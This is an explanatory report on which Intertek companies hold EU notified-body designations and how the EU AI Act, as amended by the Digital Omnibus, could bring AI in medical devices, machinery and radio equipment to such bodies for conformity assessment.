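# Intertek as an EU notified body and its possible role under the EU AI Act

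## What a notified body is and which Intertek companies are one

Intertek is a London-based group that manufacturers pay to test their products, inspect their factories and certify that they meet a given standard or law. Intertek (2026) reports more than 1,000 laboratories and offices in over 100 countries. Some of its subsidiaries are also notified bodies, which are independent assessors that an EU state has designated under a particular law and notified to the European Commission. Certain products cannot go on sale in the EU until a notified body has checked them. The EU's 2024 AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some checks, so the designations Intertek companies already hold are a natural starting point for judging what role the group could play under it.

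### How a product gets its CE mark

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. Under the EU's product laws, it ends when the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies. Public authorities don't award it, and many products carry it without any check by an outside body.

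For example, machine makers can usually carry out the whole assessment on their own responsibility and need a notified body only in some circumstances, according to *IFA test and certification body for products*, a guide from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association. The rules for radio equipment are similar. RISE, a Swedish research institute and notified body for radio, says a manufacturer can show efficient use of the radio spectrum by testing to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, cited in the EU's Official Journal, that give a presumption of compliance with the legal requirements they cover. Where no such standard is available, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body.

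That certificate usually follows a type examination, in which the body studies a product's technical design and certifies that it meets the law. The Italian subsidiary's *Regulation for Product Certification Regulation PPE (EU) 2016/425* sets out the procedure for protective equipment. The manufacturer submits a risk analysis, a technical file, samples of the product and a draft declaration of conformity, not yet signed or dated. Intertek checks the documents, arranges tests on the samples (generally at an accredited laboratory) and passes the file to a committee that decides on the certificate. The manufacturer may sign the declaration only after a positive decision. At least for radio equipment, the manufacturer must also choose a single notified body and declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another, so it cannot apply to several and pick the most favourable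 decision.

A type examination checks a product's design but not whether the factory keeps building to it. For protective equipment in the middle risk category, the manufacturer checks its own production. For the highest category, Intertek also tests products at random intervals, and its four-digit number then appears beside the CE mark, as in "CE 2575". Radio equipment carries the CE mark without this number even when Intertek has examined it. Under Intertek's *EU RED Notified Body Certification Agreement* (2022), a type-examination certificate does not entitle the holder to print the number. The manufacturer would need an assessment of its full quality system, known as Module H, which Intertek did not offer.

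Notified bodies must also stay independent of the companies they assess. The Italian rules bar the body from designing or marketing the products it certifies and from giving their makers technical assistance. The wider group's marketing is in slight tension with this requirement. In its January 2026 announcement on batteries, Intertek offered regulatory advice, testing and notified-body assessment together as a "single-source solution", without explaining how it would keep the advice separate from the assessment.

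### Accreditation, designation and notification

A company usually becomes a notified body in four steps, according to Accredia (2025), Italy's national accreditation body. First, an accreditation body checks that the company is competent for the work and accredits it. The competent national authorities then authorise it for the purpose of notification. Next, the notifying authority, the national authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, notifies the company to the European Commission. Last, the company appears in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies and the scope of each designation. Manufacturers can then apply to it for certificates with legal effect.

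Accreditation is an expert finding that a body is competent, while notification gives the body its function under EU law. Intertek Semko AB, the group's Swedish electrical testing company, went through both steps for batteries. Its accreditation scope is dated 18 December 2025, and Intertek announced the accreditation on 28 January 2026, but the group could not report until March that NANDO listed Semko as notified body 0413. The two steps are easy to confuse, and even in March Intertek wrote that Semko was "officially accredited as Notified Body 0413".

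Some accreditations are not tied to a notification. *Scope of accreditation* (2024), from Sweden's accreditation body Swedac, lists the group's medical company under accreditation number 10426 for certifying management systems against ISO 13485, the international quality standard for makers of medical devices. An ISO 13485 certificate may well help a manufacturer prepare for EU approval, but it does not replace the certificate that EU law requires.

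### One company, one law, stated products

A notified body designation belongs to one legal entity, under one law, for stated kinds of product, so "Intertek is a notified body" is shorthand. On its web page about machinery, Intertek calls itself a notified body for a dozen or so laws, from the one on explosive atmospheres to the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer could not safely rely on this list, because it gives no company name or notified body number for any of the laws, and it cites a 2006 low-voltage directive and a 2004 electromagnetic compatibility directive, both of which the EU has since replaced.

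The companies behind the shorthand are these, with the UK ones included because their names and numbers look so similar:

| Company | Law | Number | Status and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intertek Medical Notified Body AB (Sweden) | Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | 2862 | EU notified body; most device types, including software, but no active implants |
| Intertek Semko AB (Sweden) | Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU | 0413 | EU notified body; radio equipment, by type examination |
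| Intertek Italia S.p.A. | Protective equipment Regulation (EU) 2016/425 | 2575 | EU notified body; no machinery or radio designation confirmed |
| Intertek Deutschland GmbH | Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | None confirmed | Accredited by December 2025; EU notification unconfirmed |
| Intertek Medical Notified Body UK Ltd | UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | 8532 | UK approved body; medical devices, including software |
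| Intertek Testing & Certification Ltd (UK) | UK machinery, radio and other product regulations | 0359 | UK approved body and Northern Ireland notified body |

The medical company and Semko share a street address in Kista, Stockholm, Sweden, but each has its own notified body number and scope. Swedac's register still lists the old medical devices directive, 93/42/EEC, under Semko, with a scope dated 2019. The medical company holds the designation under the current medical law.

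### The medical device designation

Intertek Medical Notified Body AB has the designation most relevant to software. Sweden designated it on 15 May 2020 under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU law that governs most medical devices. It was the fourteenth notified body designated under the MDR and the first in Sweden (Mezher, 2020, *Swedish notified body is 14th designated under MDR*). The EU had just postponed the date the MDR would begin to apply to 26 May 2021, a year after the designation. The designation covered a range of non-active devices, as well as active devices (broadly, those that need a power source) that stay outside the body. It excluded active implants such as pacemakers, for which the company had held no designation under the earlier directive either.

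In July 2025 Intertek (2025) announced that its MDR scope had been extended by 16 codes, the units in which the MDR divides up a notified body's competence. The additions included products that contain medicinal substances, devices made with human or animal tissue, devices based on nanomaterials, custom-made implants in the highest risk class, and products that the MDR regulates even though they have no medical purpose. Intertek said the extension gave it the largest MDR scope in Sweden, but a manufacturer can learn little from this about how the body compares with those elsewhere in Europe.

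Body 2862's current scope includes software under two codes. Intertek's published list of the body's codes, last updated in June 2025, has 66 entries and already includes the categories that the group announced in July. MDA 0315, "Software", covers programs that are medical devices in their own right. MDS 1009 covers devices that incorporate software, use it or are controlled by it. Neither code carries a restriction. Intertek did not name software among the additions it announced in July, so the body may well have held both codes earlier.

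The list has no separate code for AI, so a program that uses machine learning to read scans would be treated like any other software. These codes authorise the body to assess it only under the MDR. The AI Act's own rules determine whether the body can also assess it under that Act.

For software, as for nearly everything else on the list, the body can audit the manufacturer's quality management system (Annex IX, chapter I of the MDR), examine the device's technical documentation (Annex IX, chapter II) and assess quality assurance in production (Annex XI, part A). The list does not include Annex X, the MDR's version of type examination. The assessors therefore look at how a software company develops and maintains its product as well as at the product's technical documentation.

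The list still omits active implants, and it also omits in vitro diagnostic tests, which fall under a separate EU regulation. The entry for contraceptive devices covers only condoms, and the entry for reprocessed devices excludes single-use products. None of these limits applies specifically to software. The designation appears to be in active use, since *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026), from TEAM-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, still includes the company under number 2862.

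### Radio equipment and machinery

Semko is the group's confirmed notified body for radio equipment. Swedac's register lists it under the Radio Equipment Directive with "radio equipment" as the whole product group, and the 2022 certification agreement names it as the contracting company. Its number is 0413, the same one NANDO shows for batteries, because the Commission gives each body a single number for all the laws it works under. The procedure it offers is type examination, in which Semko reviews the technical file against the essential requirements in Article 3 of the Directive and issues a certificate. If the manufacturer later changes the design, Semko has to validate the change and issue a new certificate before the altered product goes on the market.

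Machinery is less settled because the EU is replacing the law. Directive 2006/42/EC applies until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) takes over. Annex IV of the Directive lists especially dangerous machines. A manufacturer of one of these must use a notified body if no harmonised standard covers all the essential safety requirements, or if it has not built the machine to those standards, as DGUV's *CE marking in accordance with the EC Machinery Directive* explains. The new Regulation keeps that approach for part of its own list and adds a stricter group, Annex I, Part A, which always requires an independent assessment, whatever standards the manufacturer has followed. Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machinery* describes both conditions.

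Intertek's documented progress is under the new law, the Machinery Regulation. On 5 December 2025, Intertek (2025) announced that Intertek Deutschland GmbH had gained accreditation towards becoming a notified body under the regulation. The group expected designation and a NANDO entry by the end of that month and promised an update. The announcement gives no body number, and whether the entry followed remains unconfirmed. The battery case suggests that a delay of some months would not be unusual. Until NANDO or the German notifying authority confirms the designation, the German company is accurately described as accredited, not notified. Its entry in the directory of DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, does not resolve the question, because it lists the company as a certification body for products under a certificate dated June 2022, well before the announcement.

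The only source for the old Directive is the group's own web page, where it claims to be a notified body for all the machinery in Annex IV. The claim may be right, but it doesn't name a specific Intertek company. Swedac lists no machinery under Semko. Intertek Italia's known designations do not include machinery or radio equipment.

The German question matters to customers in practice because a manufacturer with a machine in Part A needs a body with a completed designation by 20 January 2027, and accreditation alone is not enough. Notified bodies can already issue type-examination certificates under the new Regulation, but manufacturers can use them only from that date, according to guidance that the notified bodies for machinery have agreed among themselves, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A certificate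 is valid for at most five years from the day of issue, even if it is issued before manufacturers can use it.

Semko also works under product laws on electromagnetic compatibility and batteries, among others. Intertek (2019) announced designations for Intertek Italia covering explosive atmospheres, gas appliances and boiler efficiency.

### The British companies

Since leaving the EU, the UK has run its own system for Great Britain, with "approved bodies" in place of notified bodies and a UKCA mark in place of the CE mark. Despite its name, Intertek Medical Notified Body UK Ltd is an approved body (number 8532). According to the UK government's *List of UK approved bodies for medical devices* (2025), it can issue UKCA certification under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and its designation runs until 24 August 2028. Its certificates do not give devices access to the EU market. The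 scope set out by the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, also includes software and devices that incorporate software, though under different codes and procedures from those of the MDR. The MHRA records the company's accreditation by UKAS, the UK's accreditation service, separately from its approval.

The government's register entry for the second British company, *Intertek Testing & Certification Ltd* (2024), number 0359, covers machinery and radio equipment, the two fields in which readers may most want to find an Intertek company. It lists the company as an approved body for Great Britain and a notified body for Northern Ireland, where EU product rules still apply. The Northern Ireland status covers only that market, so a manufacturer selling a machine in France or Germany cannot use a certificate issued under it in place of one from a body in the EU.

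## Which AI products the AI Act sends to a notified body

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, can often do the assessment itself. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because it is used in one of the sensitive fields in Annex III, such as hiring or education. The providers of most Annex III systems do their own assessments, so notified bodies can expect most of their AI work to come from regulated products.

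### The test for AI in products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a product is high-risk only if two conditions are met. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the product law must require a third-party assessment before the product goes on sale. If the manufacturer may certify the product alone, the AI inside it is not high-risk under this article, even if people's safety depends on it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording.

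The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, which includes the laws on medical devices, radio equipment and toys. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft, and the EU has to write the high-risk requirements into each Section B law separately. AI in a Section B product can therefore count as high-risk without going through the AI Act's own conformity assessment.

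The EU tightened the first condition through the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. A safety component still either fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The Omnibus adds that a component fulfils a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to them. The provider determines that purpose, according to recital 7 of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which reproduces the text Parliament adopted in June.

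The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) brings back any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, lift software that only shortens waiting times would fall outside the definition, unless a fault could make the lift move with its doors open. The exclusion probably narrows the definition only modestly, because a provider cannot escape the rules by calling a dangerous function a convenience. It does not affect AI that is itself a regulated product, as much medical software is.

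The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The Omnibus postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems placed on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer that launches an Annex I product in early 2028 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without an AI Act assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged.

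### Medical devices: software that reads chest scans

A program that checks chest scans for signs of disease is usually itself a medical device, so it meets the first condition without being a safety component of another product. Its risk class under the MDR determines whether it meets the second. Rule 11 in the MDR's Annex VIII puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

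The exact class depends on what the manufacturer intends the program to do. A program that measures nodules a radiologist has already found might stay in IIa, while one that decides which patients with a suspected collapsed lung a doctor sees first could be in IIb or III. The difference hardly matters for the AI Act, because a notified body has to take part in the assessment for all three classes, and this makes the chest-scan program high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures for each type of product, and for these classes it lists no route that lets a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards.

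The MDR is in Section A, so Article 43(3) of the AI Act applies. The provider follows the MDR procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. A customer of Intertek's Swedish medical company would therefore go through one procedure for both laws. The Commission may still reduce the AI part of the assessment. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in the main law. These can limit specific AI Act requirements where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection.

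A pending reform of the MDR could change this route. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported. A notified body would still have to assess the chest-scan program under the MDR, but AI-specific requirements would apply to it only through the medical device rules. The device industry supports the change. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI pathology software for detecting cancer. Its maker must already show clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer.

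Parliament backed the same move on 26 March 2026, during the Omnibus negotiations, according to Medical Device Network. The Council preferred to keep devices under both laws, and MedTech Europe reported that the Council's position prevailed. That left the question mainly to the MDR reform.

Medical devices stay in Section A for now because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text of the reform. In June 2026, a Council progress report found that governments needed to do more work before they could agree on a negotiating position. Ministers then handed the file to the Irish presidency, according to Paquiry's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. Parliament's public health committee has approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.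 It is unconfirmed whether those revisions keep the move to Section B. A Parliament vote was due in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Machinery: a robot that learns to avoid people

The Omnibus has already made this change for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation to Section B, on the grounds that it and the AI Act might overlap and that the sector needed simpler rules. For example, a warehouse robot might slow down or stop when its cameras detect a person, using a machine learning system that keeps adjusting itself in use. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, determines whether a notified body must assess that robot.

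Third-party assessment is always compulsory for products listed in Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation. These include machinery whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and safety components of that kind sold separately. A notified body must be involved whether the manufacturer chooses a type examination combined with its own production control, an inspection of the individual machine, or approval of its full quality system.

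Two parts of that wording limit its reach. The learning system has to ensure a safety function, so a robot that uses machine learning only to plan how it picks up boxes would not be in this category. The behaviour also has to be "self-evolving", and Jacobs and colleagues point out that the rule does not extend to other kinds of AI. On a literal reading, a model that the manufacturer trains once and then locks does not evolve, so the manufacturer would need a notified body only if the robot fell into another listed category. This is an inference from the wording, and a manufacturer with a locked model would be wise to check with the authorities before relying on it.

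The Omnibus also requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements and its rules on quality management, automatically generated logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), so they probably would not apply to a robot's locked model if it falls outside the third-party rule.

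For about eighteen months, then, notified bodies will assess self-evolving safety functions under the Machinery Regulation without the new AI requirements. They should not need a designation under the AI Act for this work, because that Act's articles on conformity assessment do not apply to Section B products. Intertek would need a designation as a machinery body, which its German company was still seeking when it announced its accreditation in December 2025.

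### Radio equipment: a connected cooker guard

Most AI in connected consumer devices fails the first condition. The voice assistant in a smart speaker, for example, is there for convenience, and its failure would not normally endanger anyone. A Wi-Fi cooker guard, however, is a sensor that cuts the power when its AI predicts that a pan is about to catch fire. That AI is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm, and the device falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is in Section A.

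The outcome then depends on why the Directive would require a notified body. According to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, a manufacturer can always assess its own compliance with the requirements on electrical safety and electromagnetic compatibility in Article 3(1). It needs a notified body only if it has not fully applied harmonised standards for the use of radio spectrum or for the additional requirements in Article 3(3).

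If the maker of the cooker guard has not applied the spectrum standards, it must go to a notified body such as Intertek Semko, but this does not make the AI high-risk. Under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment does not count towards high-risk status if the product needs it "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety". The article gives spectrum and interference as examples, provided that they do not affect health and safety.

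It does not mention cybersecurity, so the position has to be inferred. The Directive's cybersecurity requirements, in Article 3(3), protect networks, personal data and users' money. These are risks other than health and safety, and the words "in particular" before the examples show that the list is not exhaustive. An assessment that the Directive requires only for cybersecurity therefore probably does not make the AI high-risk either. However, an attacker who disabled the cooker guard could cause a fire, so the cybersecurity assessment arguably concerns safety too. That argument has some force for this device, but it relies on a consequence of an attack, while Article 6(1c) depends on the risk that makes the assessment compulsory.

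The problem may matter less if product cybersecurity moves from the Directive to the Cyber Resilience Act, a newer law on products with digital elements. That Act is not in Annex I, so an assessment required only by it would not satisfy Article 6(1). If this reading is right, very little radio equipment will become high-risk through the Directive. The most likely exceptions are devices that need a notified body for features giving access to emergency services, which Article 3(3) also covers, because those features do concern health and safety.

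### When harmonised standards replace the notified body

Even when AI in a Section A product is high-risk, the manufacturer may not need a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Article 43(3) of the AI Act preserves that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications (which the Commission can adopt as a substitute) covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

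For example, a manufacturer that has fully applied the toy standards can assess a toy itself, but otherwise it needs a type examination by a notified body. If the toy contained high-risk AI, such as a system that brakes a ride-on car before it hits something, the manufacturer would have to apply both the toy standards and the AI standards to avoid the notified body. The maker of the chest-scan program does not have this option under the MDR. Article 43(3) no longer applies to machinery.

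Before the Omnibus, it was unclear whether the AI in such products was high-risk. It would be high-risk only if the law required a third-party assessment, and manufacturers could avoid that assessment by applying standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that the AI should still count as high-risk, since otherwise the standards option in Article 43(3) would have no purpose. The final Omnibus text supports their reading. According to recital 20, manufacturers keep the option for products "in which a high-risk AI system is embedded", which implies that a product can contain high-risk AI and still qualify for self-assessment.

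The option is still mostly theoretical. The Commission asked the European standards organisations for AI standards in May 2023, and Jacobs and colleagues described them as still pending in an article published in July 2026. No complete set is confirmed to have been cited in the Official Journal since then. Unless a complete set is cited or common specifications take its place, manufacturers of these products will have to use a notified body when the rules start in August 2028. The standards organisations still have time to finish, and each standard they complete could reduce the demand for notified bodies.

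Standards also affect the choice of procedure under Annex III, but only for biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorisation of people and emotion recognition. Providers of these systems can choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. Separate arrangements apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. Providers of other Annex III systems follow the self-assessment procedure. These systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates a person's credit, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives as examples of high-risk uses. If an Annex III system is also high-risk because it is part of a Section A product, the provider follows the procedure in the product law.

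### The case against borrowing product-law procedures

Jacobs, Kuch and their co-authors work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, though they write in their own names. They argue that the AI Act relies too heavily on laws mostly written without AI in mind. They object, for example, that the Act classes products as high-risk based on whether product laws require third-party assessment. Those laws require it for products that were already dangerous, and the Act does not account for whether AI has made a previously harmless product riskier. According to the Act's own recital 64, machinery and medical devices with AI may carry risks that the product laws do not address.

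Jacobs and colleagues also found that the law can waive third-party assessment even for dangerous products. Most custom-made medical devices in the higher risk classes do not need it, apart from class III implants, so AI in the exempt devices is not high-risk under Article 6(1). They call for urgent correction and give custom-made diagnostic software as an example. The gap may be narrow for software, because the MDR reserves the custom-made category for devices made to a written prescription for a particular patient, and a hospital's ordinary chest-scan program would not qualify.

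Their other main objection is that a single inspection of a learning system is inconclusive. Such a system can get worse in use, or become more biased as its outputs affect the data it later learns from. A type examination followed by the manufacturer's own production control may work well for a helmet, whose design stays the same, but it does not require the notified body to audit how the company manages quality or to keep checking it afterwards. They therefore want notified bodies to examine both the system and the organisation behind it.

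EU legislators explained the borrowed procedures in the Omnibus recitals. According to recital 37, the AI Act's requirements deal with risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and complement the product laws without duplicating them. Companies can build the extra checks into their existing risk and quality systems. In recital 20, the legislators defend manufacturers' freedom to choose among the procedures in the product law, and reject the idea that high-risk AI should automatically require a notified body. These are reasonable arguments for avoiding a parallel assessment, but they answer the first objection less well, because the complementary requirements don't apply to a product that never counts as high-risk.

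For high-risk AI that goes to a notified body under Section A, the Omnibus resolves most of the objection that Jacobs and colleagues raised about the assessments. They analysed the Commission's proposal of November 2025, which would have added an assessment of the quality management system but removed the AI Act's rules on examining the technical documentation. They warned that some notified bodies might then check the organisation without checking the AI. The final Article 43(3) requires both checks and also applies the AI Act's rules on continued surveillance of the quality system.

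Their objection to the classification still applies, because the Omnibus kept the link to third-party assessment in the product law and, with Article 6(1c), reduced the number of assessments that count. Their objection to the assessments may also apply again to machinery. The delegated acts must include quality management requirements, but the manufacturer of the learning robot will still be able to choose a type examination with its own production control. Unless the EU changes that procedure as well, the manufacturer could be required to run a quality system for its AI that no notified body has to audit.

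## How an existing notified body gains the power to assess AI

A notified body that already checks medical devices or radio equipment can also check the AI in them if its national authority has examined its independence and its knowledge of AI. Under the amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act, it must also apply for a separate designation under that Act by 28 January 2028. The law is unclear on whether the body may keep assessing AI after that date while it waits for a decision. This matters because the AI duties for these products begin only in August 2028.

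### What the body has to check

In addition to its usual product assessment, the notified body checks the AI system against the Act's technical requirements, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. It also checks the provider's quality management system for designing, developing and testing AI. The rules for these checks come from Annex VII, the Act's own procedure for assessment by a notified body. Article 43(3) applies only some points of that annex to regulated products, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows.

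Suppose the maker of the chest-scan program applies to Intertek's Swedish medical company. The maker has to provide a list of the AI systems that its quality system covers, technical documentation for each, and documentation of the quality system. It can build the AI elements into the quality system it already runs under the MDR. The notified body then decides whether the quality system meets Article 17 of the AI Act and gives its reasons.

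Next, the body examines the technical documentation. For this program, the maker would have to describe where its training scans came from, how it selected and labelled them, how it tested the program and how accurate the results are for particular groups of patients. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

The documentation may leave gaps. For example, it might report high overall accuracy but include very few scans from older patients. Point 4.3 of Annex VII allows the body full access to the relevant training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, but only as far as it needs. Point 4.4 allows it to ask the maker for more evidence or further tests. If the maker's tests do not satisfy the body, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.

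The body can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numerical values learned in training). Under point 4.5, it must first exhaust all other reasonable means of checking compliance, and it must give reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. Most assessments will therefore probably rely on documents, data and test results rather than on inspecting the model itself.

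If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with them, and the maker must retrain the program before applying again. The maker can reduce this risk by collecting scans from the kinds of hospital where it plans to sell. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet one of the data requirements if its data reflect the setting in which it will be used.

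After approval, the notified body audits the quality system periodically, and the maker must let it into the premises where the AI is designed, developed and tested. The maker must also tell the body about any intended change to the quality system or the list of AI systems it covers. A substantial modification to an AI system requires a new assessment. If the AI keeps learning in use, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

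Article 43(3) leaves out the points of Annex VII that create a separate AI certificate, so the chest-scan program would apparently receive only its MDR certificate, which would also cover the AI requirements. This creates a small problem for later audits, because point 5.3 allows the body to run additional tests on AI systems that hold the separate certificate, which the program would not have. A body could reasonably treat the MDR certificate as equivalent, but the Act does not expressly provide for this.

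### Which bodies qualify before they are designated

A body notified under a Section A law can start this work without an AI Act designation if its authority has already checked its compliance with four of the twelve paragraphs of Article 31:

- **Article 31(4), independence.** The body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the AI system.
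- **Article 31(5), conflicts of interest.** The body, its top management and its assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that might conflict with their independence, consultancy in particular, which is relevant to a group that also sells advice on AI.
- **Article 31(10), integrity and competence.** The body must work with the highest professional integrity and have the competence that the specific field requires.
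- **Article 31(11), staff.** The body must always have enough people who know the relevant types of AI, data and data computing, and the Act's technical requirements.

An established body should find the two paragraphs on independence fairly easy to meet, because product laws already impose similar rules, such as those Intertek Italia follows for protective equipment. The requirement for AI staff is newer and probably harder to meet. Under Article 33, a body may subcontract some of the work if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the result and needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work.

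The Omnibus also tightened the proof required. According to the official EU text, the assessment behind the existing notification must itself provide the evidence that the body meets the requirements in the four paragraphs, so a body cannot simply declare that it has hired AI specialists since then.

This could be a problem for Intertek's medical company. Sweden designated it in May 2020, four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the original assessment could not have tested it against Article 31(11). The Swedish authority may have looked at the company's AI expertise later, perhaps when it extended the company's scope in 2025, but this is unconfirmed. The company's MDR software codes do not show that anyone has checked its staff's knowledge of training data or machine learning.

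### Does the power end in January 2028?

Article 43(3) gives the date as 28 January 2028, although eighteen months from the Omnibus's entry into force on 27 July 2026 is 27 January. The difference is unlikely to matter, since a careful body would apply well before either date. What happens to the body's power afterwards matters much more.

Article 43(3) requires existing bodies to apply by the deadline but sets no end date for their power to assess AI. Recital 18 describes that power as lasting "for 18 months from 27 July 2026". This wording does not appear to be an error introduced at publication, because the text Parliament adopted in June, which the Council of the EU reproduced, already counted 18 months from the entry into force.

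If the recital is right, existing bodies will lose the power about six months before the AI duties for Annex I products begin on 2 August 2028. They could use it only for early assessments of products that do not yet have to comply. These would still have some value, because the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not Article 43, which has applied since 2 August 2026, so a manufacturer could in principle have its assessment done early. But if a product was ready only in spring 2028, when demand would probably be rising, a body without a designation could not assess it.

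Two other passages seem to favour an even stricter reading. According to recital 43 and the introduction to the new Annex XIV, only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out its conformity assessments. Unlike a recital, an annex is binding. But if this rule were taken literally, existing bodies would have no power to assess AI even now, and the passage in Article 43(3) that grants that power would have no effect. It makes more sense to read Annex XIV as the general rule and Article 43(3) as a temporary exception.

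A body that applies on time probably keeps its power until the authority decides on its application. A recital can help explain an article but cannot override it, and the legislators are unlikely to have created a transitional power that expires before the duties it was meant to serve apply. But Article 43(3) sets no time limit for the decision and does not cover a body whose application is still pending in August 2028. Recital 18 also allows bodies to apply after the 18 months, but one that did so would have a weak claim to assess AI in the meantime.

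The European Commission has planned guidelines on the competences and procedure for designation under the Act, which would be an obvious place to settle the question. It is unconfirmed whether they have been published. Until there is an official answer, a manufacturer that needs an assessment in 2028 would be safer with a body that already holds the designation.

### Applying for designation

A body applies to the notifying authority in the country where it is established. Intertek's notified bodies are separate companies, so each would apply separately. The medical company and Semko would apply in Sweden, and Intertek Italia in Italy. The group's British companies could not ordinarily apply, because Article 31(1) requires a body to be established under the law of a member state. Article 39 makes an exception for bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU.

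The application describes the assessments the body wants to carry out and the types of AI it claims to be competent to assess. At this stage the authority checks the body against all of Article 31, including the paragraphs on cybersecurity, confidentiality and liability insurance, which are not checked for the interim power. An accreditation certificate is optional. Once the authority has notified the body, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the notification includes a certificate, and two months if it relies on other documents. The body may start work only if nobody objects, or if the Commission decides after an objection that the authorisation is justified.

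The new Article 28(8) is meant to shorten this process for bodies that work under Section A laws. A body could submit a single application for both the AI Act and the product law, and the authorities would assess it once. Bodies already designated under a product law could use the same procedure to add the AI Act. During the negotiations, the Council supported the idea and Parliament deleted it from its version, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final text includes it.

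A single application is possible only where the product law provides for one. Recital 17 mentions the MDR as an example of a Section A law but does not establish that the MDR has such a procedure. The MDR dates from 2017, so only a later amendment could have added one, and it is unconfirmed whether any did. Without that procedure, Intertek's medical company would have to apply separately under the AI Act, though it could submit the documents and certificates from its MDR designation to speed up the application.

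Article 28(8) also lets a body designated under several Section A laws apply once for an AI Act designation that covers all of them. Intertek Italia could benefit, since it has announced designations for explosive atmospheres and gas appliances in addition to its work on protective equipment, and the laws on all three are in Section A. The rule would not let the medical company and Semko share an application.

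The medical company might not need the designation for its main field of work for long. If the pending reform of the MDR moves medical devices to Section B, the AI Act's rules on notified bodies will stop applying to them, as they have for machinery. But waiting for the reform before preparing would be risky, because the January 2028 deadline applies whether or not the EU has finished the reform by then.

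### The codes that set a body's scope

A designation under the AI Act covers only the types of AI it specifies. The new Annex XIV lists 22 codes in three groups. The AIP codes refer to the product laws in Section A, and the AIB codes refer to three biometric uses. The AIH codes describe the AI technique and can be combined with a code from either other group. The AIP codes start at 0102 because the Omnibus removed machinery, which was the first law in Section A.

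This is more detailed than the MDR's system, where a single code covers all software that is a device in its own right. For the chest-scan program, a notified body would plausibly need AIP 0111 for the MDR and AIH 0204 for image analysis. The law does not prescribe a set of codes for medical bodies, so the last column below estimates what a body like Intertek's would need.

| Code | Type of AI | Likely need for a medical body |
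|---|---|---|
| AIP 0111 | AI in products under the MDR | Essential |
| AIP 0112 | AI in products under the in vitro diagnostics regulation | None without a designation under that law |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video | High: chest scans and other imaging |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio | High: heart-rhythm monitoring |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data | High: risk scores based on laboratory results |
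| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text | Moderate: software that analyses clinical notes |
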